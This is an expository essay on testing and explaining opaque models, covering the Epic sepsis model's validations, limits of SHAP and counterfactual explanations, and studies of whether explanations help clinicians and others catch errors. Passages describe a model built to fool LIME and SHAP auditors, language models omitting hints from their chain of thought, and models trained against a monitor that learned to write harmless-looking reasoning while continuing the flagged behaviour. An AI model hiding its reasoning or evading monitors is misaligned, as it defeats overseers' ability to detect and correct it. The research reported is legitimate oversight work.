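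*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, far below the developer's figures. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 per cent. By these figures, only about one alert in eight was correct. Just 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so the model rarely identified sepsis that doctors had not already acted on.

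Part of the gap with Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which do not capture what matters to patients.

The researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records to test it, not an explanation of its proprietary formula. The model was a form of logistic regression, so secrecy was probably a bigger obstacle to understanding it than complexity. Testing can expose a bad model even when its owner will not disclose how it works.

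Finding out why the model failed required knowing how it was designed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's warnings were based partly on what doctors already suspected.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, which did better at every site. That fits London's argument, since the more accurate model is also harder to read. But Epic changed more than the type of model, so the comparison does not show how much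 of the improvement came from complexity.

The history also shows a weakness in relying on tests, which protect patients only if someone has to run them and act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, although the first large multi-site test of it by outside researchers did not appear until February 2026.

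### What adequate testing involves

A model that works in one hospital may fail in another. Across several studies, the first Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

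Wong and colleagues found that the second version also varies. In the table, each system's alert threshold is the score at which the model detects 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it can score.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
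| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more cases than it does at 14. The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had a blood count. The researchers excluded these patients, on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would not know they had been left out.

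Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version for almost six months at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. The software scored patients every 15 minutes. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

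Results for subgroups can differ sharply from the average. Under the definition used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The emergency department sent patients home in about two-thirds of all visits. Much of the model's apparent performance may therefore come from separating very sick people from those well enough to leave, which doctors can often do without help. Dutta and colleagues also checked results by sex, race and ethnicity. They tracked accuracy from week to week and found no decline during the study.

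Even an accurate warning may not help if it comes too late or staff ignore it. To find out whether the alerts save lives, a hospital could turn them on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths there with deaths in the other wards. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on mortality, so it does not show whether the second version saves lives.

Monitoring becomes harder once staff see the alerts. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on whether doctors order antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures, although sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. A silent test avoids this problem but must end when the hospital starts using the model.

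### What an error rate leaves out

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity as a problem to the extent that it threatens a model's ability to work in new settings or good joint decisions by doctors and machines. Buijsman focuses on joint decisions and argues that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to decide when to follow it.

A model's average accuracy gives little indication of which outputs are wrong. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 90 cases out of 100. If a doctor overrules it in ten cases chosen at random, the doctor will, on average, reverse nine correct answers and fix one wrong one, which lowers accuracy to 82 per cent. To improve on the model, the doctor needs some way to tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

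Buijsman cites experiments in which people managed this badly. In one, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

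Defenders of testing can largely meet this objection by testing the doctor and the model together, as London's trials would. Buijsman accepts that there is no outcome-based reason to reject an opaque system if it still leads to better results in practice. The experiments also do not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman admits that common kinds of explanation have done little to improve how people rely on AI.

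The objection that tests miss unusual cases is harder to answer. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, a test on 2,000 patients has an 82 per cent chance of including none of those affected (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 30,000 patients. Even a large study can have too few cases in some groups to measure accuracy. Dutta and colleagues had 1,397 visits by patients admitted from obstetrics, but only one involved sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUC was 0.80 under one definition and 0.04 under the other, and neither figure is meaningful because each depends on a single case of sepsis.

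A bigger test also cannot cover situations that nobody thought to include. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. Developers can restrict a model to tested conditions and watch for new errors, but monitoring detects an error only after it has happened. A trial of the pneumonia model might have revealed the danger to asthmatic patients by sending some of them home. The researchers who read the rule about asthma saw the danger without putting anyone at risk. London's restriction would also have protected those patients if the hospital had recognised that choosing whom to send home was an untested use.

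Testing a model cannot give people the reasons for its decisions. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that its model is right about 90 per cent of applicants, the applicant still does not know what counted against them. Buijsman notes that someone may accept all the facts in their file and still dispute the reasoning, but they need to know the reasoning to do so. Publishing the model's purpose and error rates lets people object to the system as a whole, but does little to help them challenge a single decision.

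Buijsman proposes keeping opaque models away from decisions that people need explained. In one example, a health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. Few people demand reasons for being paid, so the insurer can defend these payments by showing that the software is reliable. An employee examines the remaining claims without AI assistance and can give reasons for any refusal. In another example, a system suggests which tests would help establish whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors base the diagnosis on the results.

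This arrangement has drawbacks. People whose claims go to an employee may wait longer for payment, and nobody can tell them why the software did not approve their claim immediately. If a bank used the same system for loans, its staff would also decide the difficult applications without the model's help. The bank would then lose any accuracy the model could have added on those applications, including every one the bank refused.

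## Whether explanations made after training describe the model

A bank that uses a black-box model to decide difficult applications has to rely on explanations computed after training to give reasons for a refusal. Such an explanation can be true of one applicant, but people usually take it to mean more. An applicant who reads that late payments added 13 points to their risk will probably assume that late payments also count against other people, and that having fewer would help. Both assumptions are about how the model treats records that differ from the applicant's, and theorems and experiments have shown that they are often unreliable.

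### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues ask what someone can learn from an explanation if they know only the type of model the bank uses, such as a decision tree. Seeing the output for one applicant rules out every tree that would have given that applicant a different output, and seeing the explanation also rules out every tree that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out some way of treating other applicants that the output alone left open.

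More exactly, let *F*_predict be the set of models of the known type that match the output for this applicant, and let *F*_explain be the models in that set that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, for a random sample of other applicants, a model in *F*_predict could give a combination of outputs that no model in *F*_explain could give.

This requirement is easy to meet, because an explanation has to exclude only one combination. An explanation that only repeated the output would still fail, despite being perfectly faithful.

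The invented bank with two yes-or-no inputs gives an example that passes. Its applicant had late payments and high debts, an estimated risk of 40 per cent, and SHAP attributions of 13 and 11. Suppose the applicant knows how common each problem is but not the bank's estimates for people with neither problem (*a*), only late payments (*b*) or only high debts (*c*). The attributions imply an average estimate of 40 − 13 − 11 = 16, so *a* + *b* + *c* = 24. The SHAP formula also gives *b* − *c* = 4. Because no risk can be negative, *c* must lie between 0 and 10, and *b* between 4 and 14. The applicant can therefore be sure that fixing either problem would bring the estimate below the bank's 20 per cent threshold. To reach that conclusion, the applicant had to know that the model was very simple, as well as having the attributions.

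### How small irregularities defeat an explanation

Suppose a model uses only the applicant's income, and the explanation is the model's slope at that income, meaning how fast the estimate changes as income changes. At £30,000 the estimate is 30 per cent and the slope is minus 1 percentage point per £1,000. If the applicant knows that the model is a straight line, these two facts determine the whole model, and the estimate at £40,000 must be 20 per cent. Without knowing that, the applicant cannot work out the estimate at £40,000 from these two facts.

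Now suppose the line may have tiny wiggles that never move an estimate by more than a hundredth of a point. Nobody would notice them in the estimates, but the slope becomes worthless as an explanation. Günther and colleagues prove this as follows:

1. Take any wiggly model that gives the right output for the applicant, and any finite list of other applicants.
2. Because the list is finite, there is a gap around £30,000 that contains nobody else on it.
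3. Redraw the model inside that gap so that its slope at £30,000 equals the reported one. A narrow enough wiggle can have any slope and still be tiny.
4. The redrawn model matches the explanation, and everyone on the list keeps the same estimate.

The model could therefore treat the other applicants in any way and still have the reported slope. But if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change, a slope reported at £30,000 must hold approximately for nearby incomes.

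SHAP uses the model's outputs for many altered records, but each of those records keeps at least one of the applicant's own values. Apart from the model's overall average, the attributions therefore depend only on records that share an exact value with the applicant. If incomes vary continuously, almost nobody else has exactly the same income. Someone could build a tree of unlimited depth with a very thin slice around each of the applicant's values, set the outputs inside the slices to produce whatever attributions are needed, and set the outputs outside them to anything. The attributions would then rule out nothing about how the model treats other applicants.

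A tree with at most *K* levels of splits can't always do this, because it has at most 2^*K* end points, and fitting other applicants' estimates may leave none for the slices. SHAP is informative for such trees.

The theorem also applies to additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged. For these models, SHAP gives exactly how far each curve lies above or below its average, so the attributions are faithful to the model, but they describe only one point on each curve. A bank with an additive model can solve this problem by publishing the curves.

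A counterfactual explanation is similarly limited because it describes the model's decision for only one altered record. A bank might tell an applicant, "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000," but a complicated model could still refuse the same person at £45,100. If the bank can prove that no smaller change would have worked, the applicant also knows that the model would refuse every record closer to their own. Software usually searches for a close alternative without proving that it is the closest.

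| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Models whose slope can change arbitrarily fast | Models whose slope changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor rule | Trees of unlimited depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth and continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, or all these models if no nearer record changes the decision |

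Collecting explanations for more people does not help, because every result in the middle column still holds for any finite number of explanations, apart from a technical condition on anchors.

### Why attributions can miss the effect of a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a related result about a narrower set of methods. The proof assumes that the method is complete, so that its attributions account for the whole output, and linear, so that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP has both properties. The proof also assumes that the possible models are moderately varied, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, attributions can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves.

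For example, in the bank's income-only model, completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's estimate minus the average estimate. If these are 40 and 16, the attribution is 24, whether a small rise in income would lower the estimate, raise it or leave it unchanged. An applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether earning £1,000 more would help.

The bank can answer the question by running the model again with £1,000 more income. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that running the model repeatedly can work better than attributions once someone has specified what they want to know. Their theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose attributions don't have to add up to the output, and it doesn't show that attributions fail at other tasks, such as comparing an applicant with the average applicant.

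### How far the theorems apply to a real model

These theorems concern whole classes of models, but the bank has one model, trained on real records. Nobody designed it to have thin slices around one applicant's income, so one could reasonably object that the models in the proofs are possible but unlikely.

The experiments by Selbæk and Hammer support this reply. On new cases, the predictors they rebuilt from SHAP attributions did better than a control that averaged the black box's outputs in the same way but without explanations. The attributions for some people therefore carried information about how the model treated others, which would be very unlikely if ordinary trained models behaved like the worst cases. But each rebuilt predictor used many explanations, so the result doesn't show how far one applicant can generalise from their own explanation.

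The definition of informative is also strict, because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. If an anchor rule has a precision of 98 per cent, a regulator who picks 100 matching applicants at random should expect about 98 refusals. The chance that the model approves all 100 is 0.02¹⁰⁰, but because it is possible, the rule counts as uninformative for a deep tree. Günther and colleagues leave the question of what people can conclude with high probability to future work. They think post hoc explanations can help developers explore data and find bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, and they direct their warning at high-stakes uses.

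Every real model is limited in some way, so the favourable results apply to it, but they often guarantee little. For example, a model that adds up 300 trees, each with six levels, is equivalent to a single tree with up to 1,800 levels. The result for trees of limited depth then requires a sample of around 2¹⁸⁰⁰ applicants to guarantee that the attributions exclude anything.

A limit is useful if it is tight and the person receiving the explanation knows about it. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that their estimated risk would have been 15 per cent with an income of £45,000, and guarantees that its estimates never change by more than 1 point per £1,000 of income. The applicant then knows that their estimated risk would stay below the 20 per cent threshold at any income between £40,000 and £50,000, if nothing else changes. Few lenders could offer such a guarantee for a model made of trees,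 because its estimates jump at every split.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can be uninformative even for very simple models when two inputs always match, like the late-payment counts from two credit bureaus in an earlier example. This happens because SHAP combines the applicant's count from one bureau with other people's counts from the other, so the attributions depend partly on how the model treats mismatched records that never occur in reality.

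### Explanations that disagree, and models built to deceive them

People who use several explanation methods often get different answers about the same case. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem, and later work has found it repeatedly. Sometimes every answer is correct, because each uses a different comparison. Suppose the bank's model estimates a 12 per cent risk for a customer with late payments but no high debts. If SHAP compares this customer with the average applicant, it gives +7 points to the late payments and −11 to the low debts, which makes the low debts the most important factor. If it compares the customer with someone who has neither problem, it gives +8 to the late payments and nothing to the low debts.

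Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that any of the methods is unfaithful, but it lets a bank that wants to look fair choose the method that gives the most acceptable reasons.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could build a model that discriminates against real people while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions mainly to harmless inputs. Both methods run the model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. The developer adds a component that recognises such records, and the model applies a harmless rule to them and the discriminatory rule to real people. The explanations therefore mostly describe the harmless rule.

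The matching bureau counts would make this easy, because the model could discriminate when the two counts agree, as they do for every real customer, and stop when they differ. Günther and colleagues cite further demonstrations of manipulation, the latest from 2026, and research showing that outsiders struggle to check a set of explanations afterwards. An auditor who can run the model on real records, changing one fact such as sex, can check it much better than one who receives only the explanations.

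### Comparing explanations with random ones

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps for image classifiers. Some kinds of map changed as they should, but others barely changed and still outlined the object in the picture, so they reflected the shape of the image more than the workings of the classifier.

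Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied similar reasoning to autoencoders, the networks that researchers use to split a language model's internal numbers into nameable features. They began with artificial data built from known patterns. Each list of numbers was a sum of about 20 patterns out of a possible 3,200, and some patterns were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true patterns, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. So an autoencoder can reproduce a model's internal numbers fairly well using mostly the wrong patterns.

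Nobody knows the true patterns in a real language model, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions that had little freedom to learn. In one version, each feature's pattern had to stay close to its random starting point. The table compares scores for autoencoders trained on real language models, on a scale where 1 is best.

| What the test measures | Normal training | Closest random baseline |
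|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well one feature detects a concept, such as positive sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Whether editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted version was only partly random. Its patterns could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting directions, which left considerable room for learning. When the researchers fixed the patterns completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so training does contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders don't work.

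The same caution applies to the neuron studies described earlier, because one of them also used written descriptions to predict when a neuron would activate. A score of 0.90 on such a test means little without a random baseline's score for comparison.

Measures of explanation quality for tabular models have similar faults. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and tested whether the measures detected the damage. One established measure, infidelity, is meant to check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts, but it failed to detect shuffled values in explanations. On measures that favor short, concentrated explanations, damaged explanations scored better than intact ones. A vendor can therefore quote a good score for an explanation that describes the model poorly.

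### Reasons that language models write out

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Many write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers about this technique from 2024 and 2025. About 22 per cent relied on the written steps as an account of what the model computes. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and similar in law and finance (3 of 13).

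Under Barez and colleagues' definition, faithful steps must affect the answer, the answer must really depend on them, and they must include every important cause, though not every internal calculation. The steps should also be sound reasoning, but the researchers relax this requirement because a model may reason badly, and a faithful account would then have to include the bad reasoning.

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that suggests an answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written steps mention the hint. In one such case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal computations found that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value that would lead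 to 4.

In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Another study found 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate depends heavily on the hints and questions.

The most recent comparison is *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026). They gave eleven models hard science questions that each could normally answer, and planted a hint towards a wrong answer in the surrounding text. Their score is the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose that answer with no hint. Scores ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was among the newest models in the group, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful. Developers have since released stronger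 models than any of the eleven.

For most models, the score fell close to zero when the hint was a puzzle the model had to solve to find the suggested answer. When a model needs written steps to work something out, it is less able to leave it out of its written reasons. Those reasons may therefore be more dependable for long calculations than for quick judgements, and a language model's decision on whether to refuse a loan could easily be a quick judgement.

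Hint tests can make models' explanations look less faithful than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful about everything it includes. In some models, more than half of the chains flagged by a hint test were faithful by other measures. Giving models more computation when they answered raised the share of chains that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. This is a fair criticism of the term "unfaithful", but an explanation that left out the reason for a refusal would not reassure the applicant.

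The tests can also make models' explanations look more faithful than they are. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) notes that a model passes if it writes that the user mentioned an option and then recommends that option, even if it never writes that the user's preference influenced the choice. The paper instead checks whether the written steps include an intention to follow the preference.

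Another kind of test deletes or changes a step in the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the step probably did not matter. But the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change just because the text is strange. Replacing a patient's heart rate with zero caused the same problem.

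In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin also examined a model's internal numbers, training probes on them to predict whether the model would use a hint. The probes were as accurate before the model had written any reasoning as a second language model that read all the reasoning. Much of the information about what the model would do was therefore present before it began to give reasons, although a probe cannot show that the outcome was already fixed.

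Other evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model tried to predict how the first would answer related questions, such as whether a patient with slightly different test results has heart disease. Its predictions improved when it had the first model's explanations, and this held for every model in the study. An outsider's explanations helped less, which suggests that models have some access to how they reach their answers. An explanation can be useful evidence about a model's behaviour even when it is incomplete.

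Training models to give better reasons has had mixed results. Barez and colleagues report that penalising inconsistent explanations has helped only partly. Another experiment they describe rewarded models for written steps that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such steps while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

### How to measure it for a deployed model

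A bank can test its own explanations directly, because it can run its model on any record it likes. What it needs to find out is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's other decisions. A suitable test could work like this:

1. Choose refused applicants at random and produce the explanations that the bank would actually send them.
2. For each applicant, collect some similar real applicants, and make copies of the applicant's record with one or two facts changed. Some changes should involve facts that the explanation mentions and others should not.
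3. Ask people to predict the model's decision on each record without the explanation, then ask again with it.
4. Run the model and count the correct predictions.
5. Repeat the test with explanations that belong to other applicants.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this before-and-after comparison for language models, with both people and other models making the predictions. If people correctly predict the model's decision on 80 per cent of records without explanations and 92 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 12 of the 20 points of error, or 60 per cent. If other applicants' explanations raise the figure from 80 to 91 per cent, nearly all of the benefit came from learning about the model in general, and the explanation of the individual decision added only one percentage point.

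The bank should also test the specific claims it makes to applicants. If it tells them that a higher income would have changed the decision, it can raise the income in their records to the stated figure, and to several higher figures, and count how often the model still rejects them. If the test finds no failures among 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, because a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. People accept this kind of evidence for drugs and machines, although it falls short of the certainty required in the theorems.

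A bank that uses a language model to read loan files could remove the fact given as the reason for a decision and see whether the decision changes. It could also change something that should be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name, and look for cases where the decision changes but the stated reasons stay the same.

Someone other than the bank should choose the records and keep them secret until the test, and the model must be unable to distinguish them from real applications. Otherwise a model like the one Slack and colleagues built could pass the test. The bank would also have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model, because a new version can be just as accurate but rely on different inputs.

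## Whether explanations help people notice wrong predictions

Hospitals, courts and banks usually guard against a model's mistakes by leaving the final decision to a person. The doctor, judge or loan officer is supposed to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and an explanation should help them tell the difference. Even an explanation that accurately describes the model can fail to help, because the reader may misunderstand it or find it convincing when the prediction is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving people a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations.

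### Clinicians using a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without help, three with estimates from a standard model, and three with estimates from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

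Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) mentions another that tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions behind each estimate. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density or body fat.

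| What the clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%), in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost by using a biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, or may have reversed more than half of the loss. In either case, clinicians were clearly less accurate with a biased model and a heatmap than with no model.

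Jabbour thinks an explanation works only if the clinician understands what it means. A bright patch over the bones shows which part of the X-ray affected the estimate, but the clinician still has to realise that bone density indicates age, and that the model has used age in place of signs of infection. A written explanation that the estimate was high because of the patient's age might have worked better, but the experiment tested only heatmaps. The clinicians also had little chance to learn how a model was biased, since each saw only three biased estimates.

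### Seeing how a simple model works

Heatmaps are post hoc explanations, so a supporter of interpretable models might blame the method. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two inputs or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same price.

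People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who had the eight-input formula as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the formula was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to see whether people would notice a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few the bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see this amount corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not clearly differ in how far they moved from the formula's price.

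Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment, and their later experiments fit this idea. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the formula's, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who could see them in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

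The participants were members of the public, and in the first two experiments they received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to be careful. The results also don't contradict the pneumonia case. The researchers who noticed the asthma rule were examining a model before any hospital relied on it and could ask whether each rule made medical sense, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Rudin's claim that readable models make mistakes easier to find therefore has better support for people who audit a model than for people who use it every day.

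### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model was much more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than people working with it. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent when they saw the model's recommendation and an explanation, while the model alone scored 87.0 per cent. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't recognise any of its mistakes.

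Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The models got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions right. On the reviews, workers earned a bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the model's answers. Everyone who had a model's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for an answer to a logic question.

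On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the researchers added an explanation of that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the model's mistakes on those reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less.

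Better explanations did not solve the problem. On the reviews, highlights chosen by a person worked no better than highlights chosen by software. The researchers also presented the case for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those low-confidence predictions less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer.

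For yes-or-no questions, a simple formula shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight:

accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Here *a* is the share of the model's recommendations that are correct, *r* is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and *w* is the share of wrong ones that they accept. Suppose *a* is 84 per cent, and doctors accept 90 per cent of correct recommendations and 40 per cent of wrong ones, which makes their accuracy 85.2 per cent. If explanations raise those acceptance rates to 92 and 48 per cent, accuracy rises to 85.6 per cent, but the doctors catch only 52 per cent of the model's mistakes instead of 60. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that explanations had made its doctors better at catching mistakes.

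*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so a participant who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, judged only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 per cent) to have a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. Another of the eight found that counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.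 People can also trust an explanation more without catching more mistakes.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, also found no clear change in reliance on the AI. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases without fairness explanations and 56.6 per cent with them. The comparison included only 48 people, so the true effect could be anything from a rise of about 2 percentage points to a fall of almost 7. The measure also combines agreement with right and wrong recommendations, so even a large fall would not have shown that people were noticing mistakes.

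### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a paragraph that a doctor finds easier to read. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for diagnosing diabetes. A random forest makes the prediction, LIME produces attributions, and a language model that can look up medical texts writes the explanation. Mannocci and colleagues cite a pilot study in which people preferred such narratives to SHAP plots, but warn that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can mislead.

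As a precaution, the language model also makes its own prediction, and the doctor receives its explanation only if it agrees with the random forest. In a preliminary test, the forest was right for about 75 per cent of patients and the language model for about 71 per cent, and they agreed on 82 per cent. There are only two possible answers, so both must have been right for about 64 per cent of patients and wrong for about 18 per cent. About 18 of every 25 mistakes the forest made would therefore reach the doctor with a written explanation supporting them.

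A doctor could still treat a missing explanation as a reason for extra care. By the same arithmetic, the forest was wrong in 39 per cent of the cases without an explanation, compared with 22 per cent of those with one. Telling the doctor that two models disagreed would give the same warning.

### When checking costs less than working out the answer

A busy person has to decide whether a prediction is worth checking. In a simple model of that choice, checking is worthwhile when

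*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the prediction is wrong, *L* is the harm that checking would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. If one prediction in ten is wrong and catching a mistake saves 60 minutes of later work, a check is worth up to six minutes. An explanation can improve oversight by making a check cheaper. If it only makes predictions sound more plausible, people will underestimate *p* and check less often, which would fit the results for beer reviews and logic questions.

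Suppose a hospital's software warns that a drug is unsafe for a patient and links to a note that records an allergic reaction. Finding the note in 300 pages of records might take an hour, but reading it takes seconds, so the doctor can easily catch a false warning. When the software reports no allergies, there is no note to link to, so the doctor would have to read the whole record to find out whether the software had missed an allergy.

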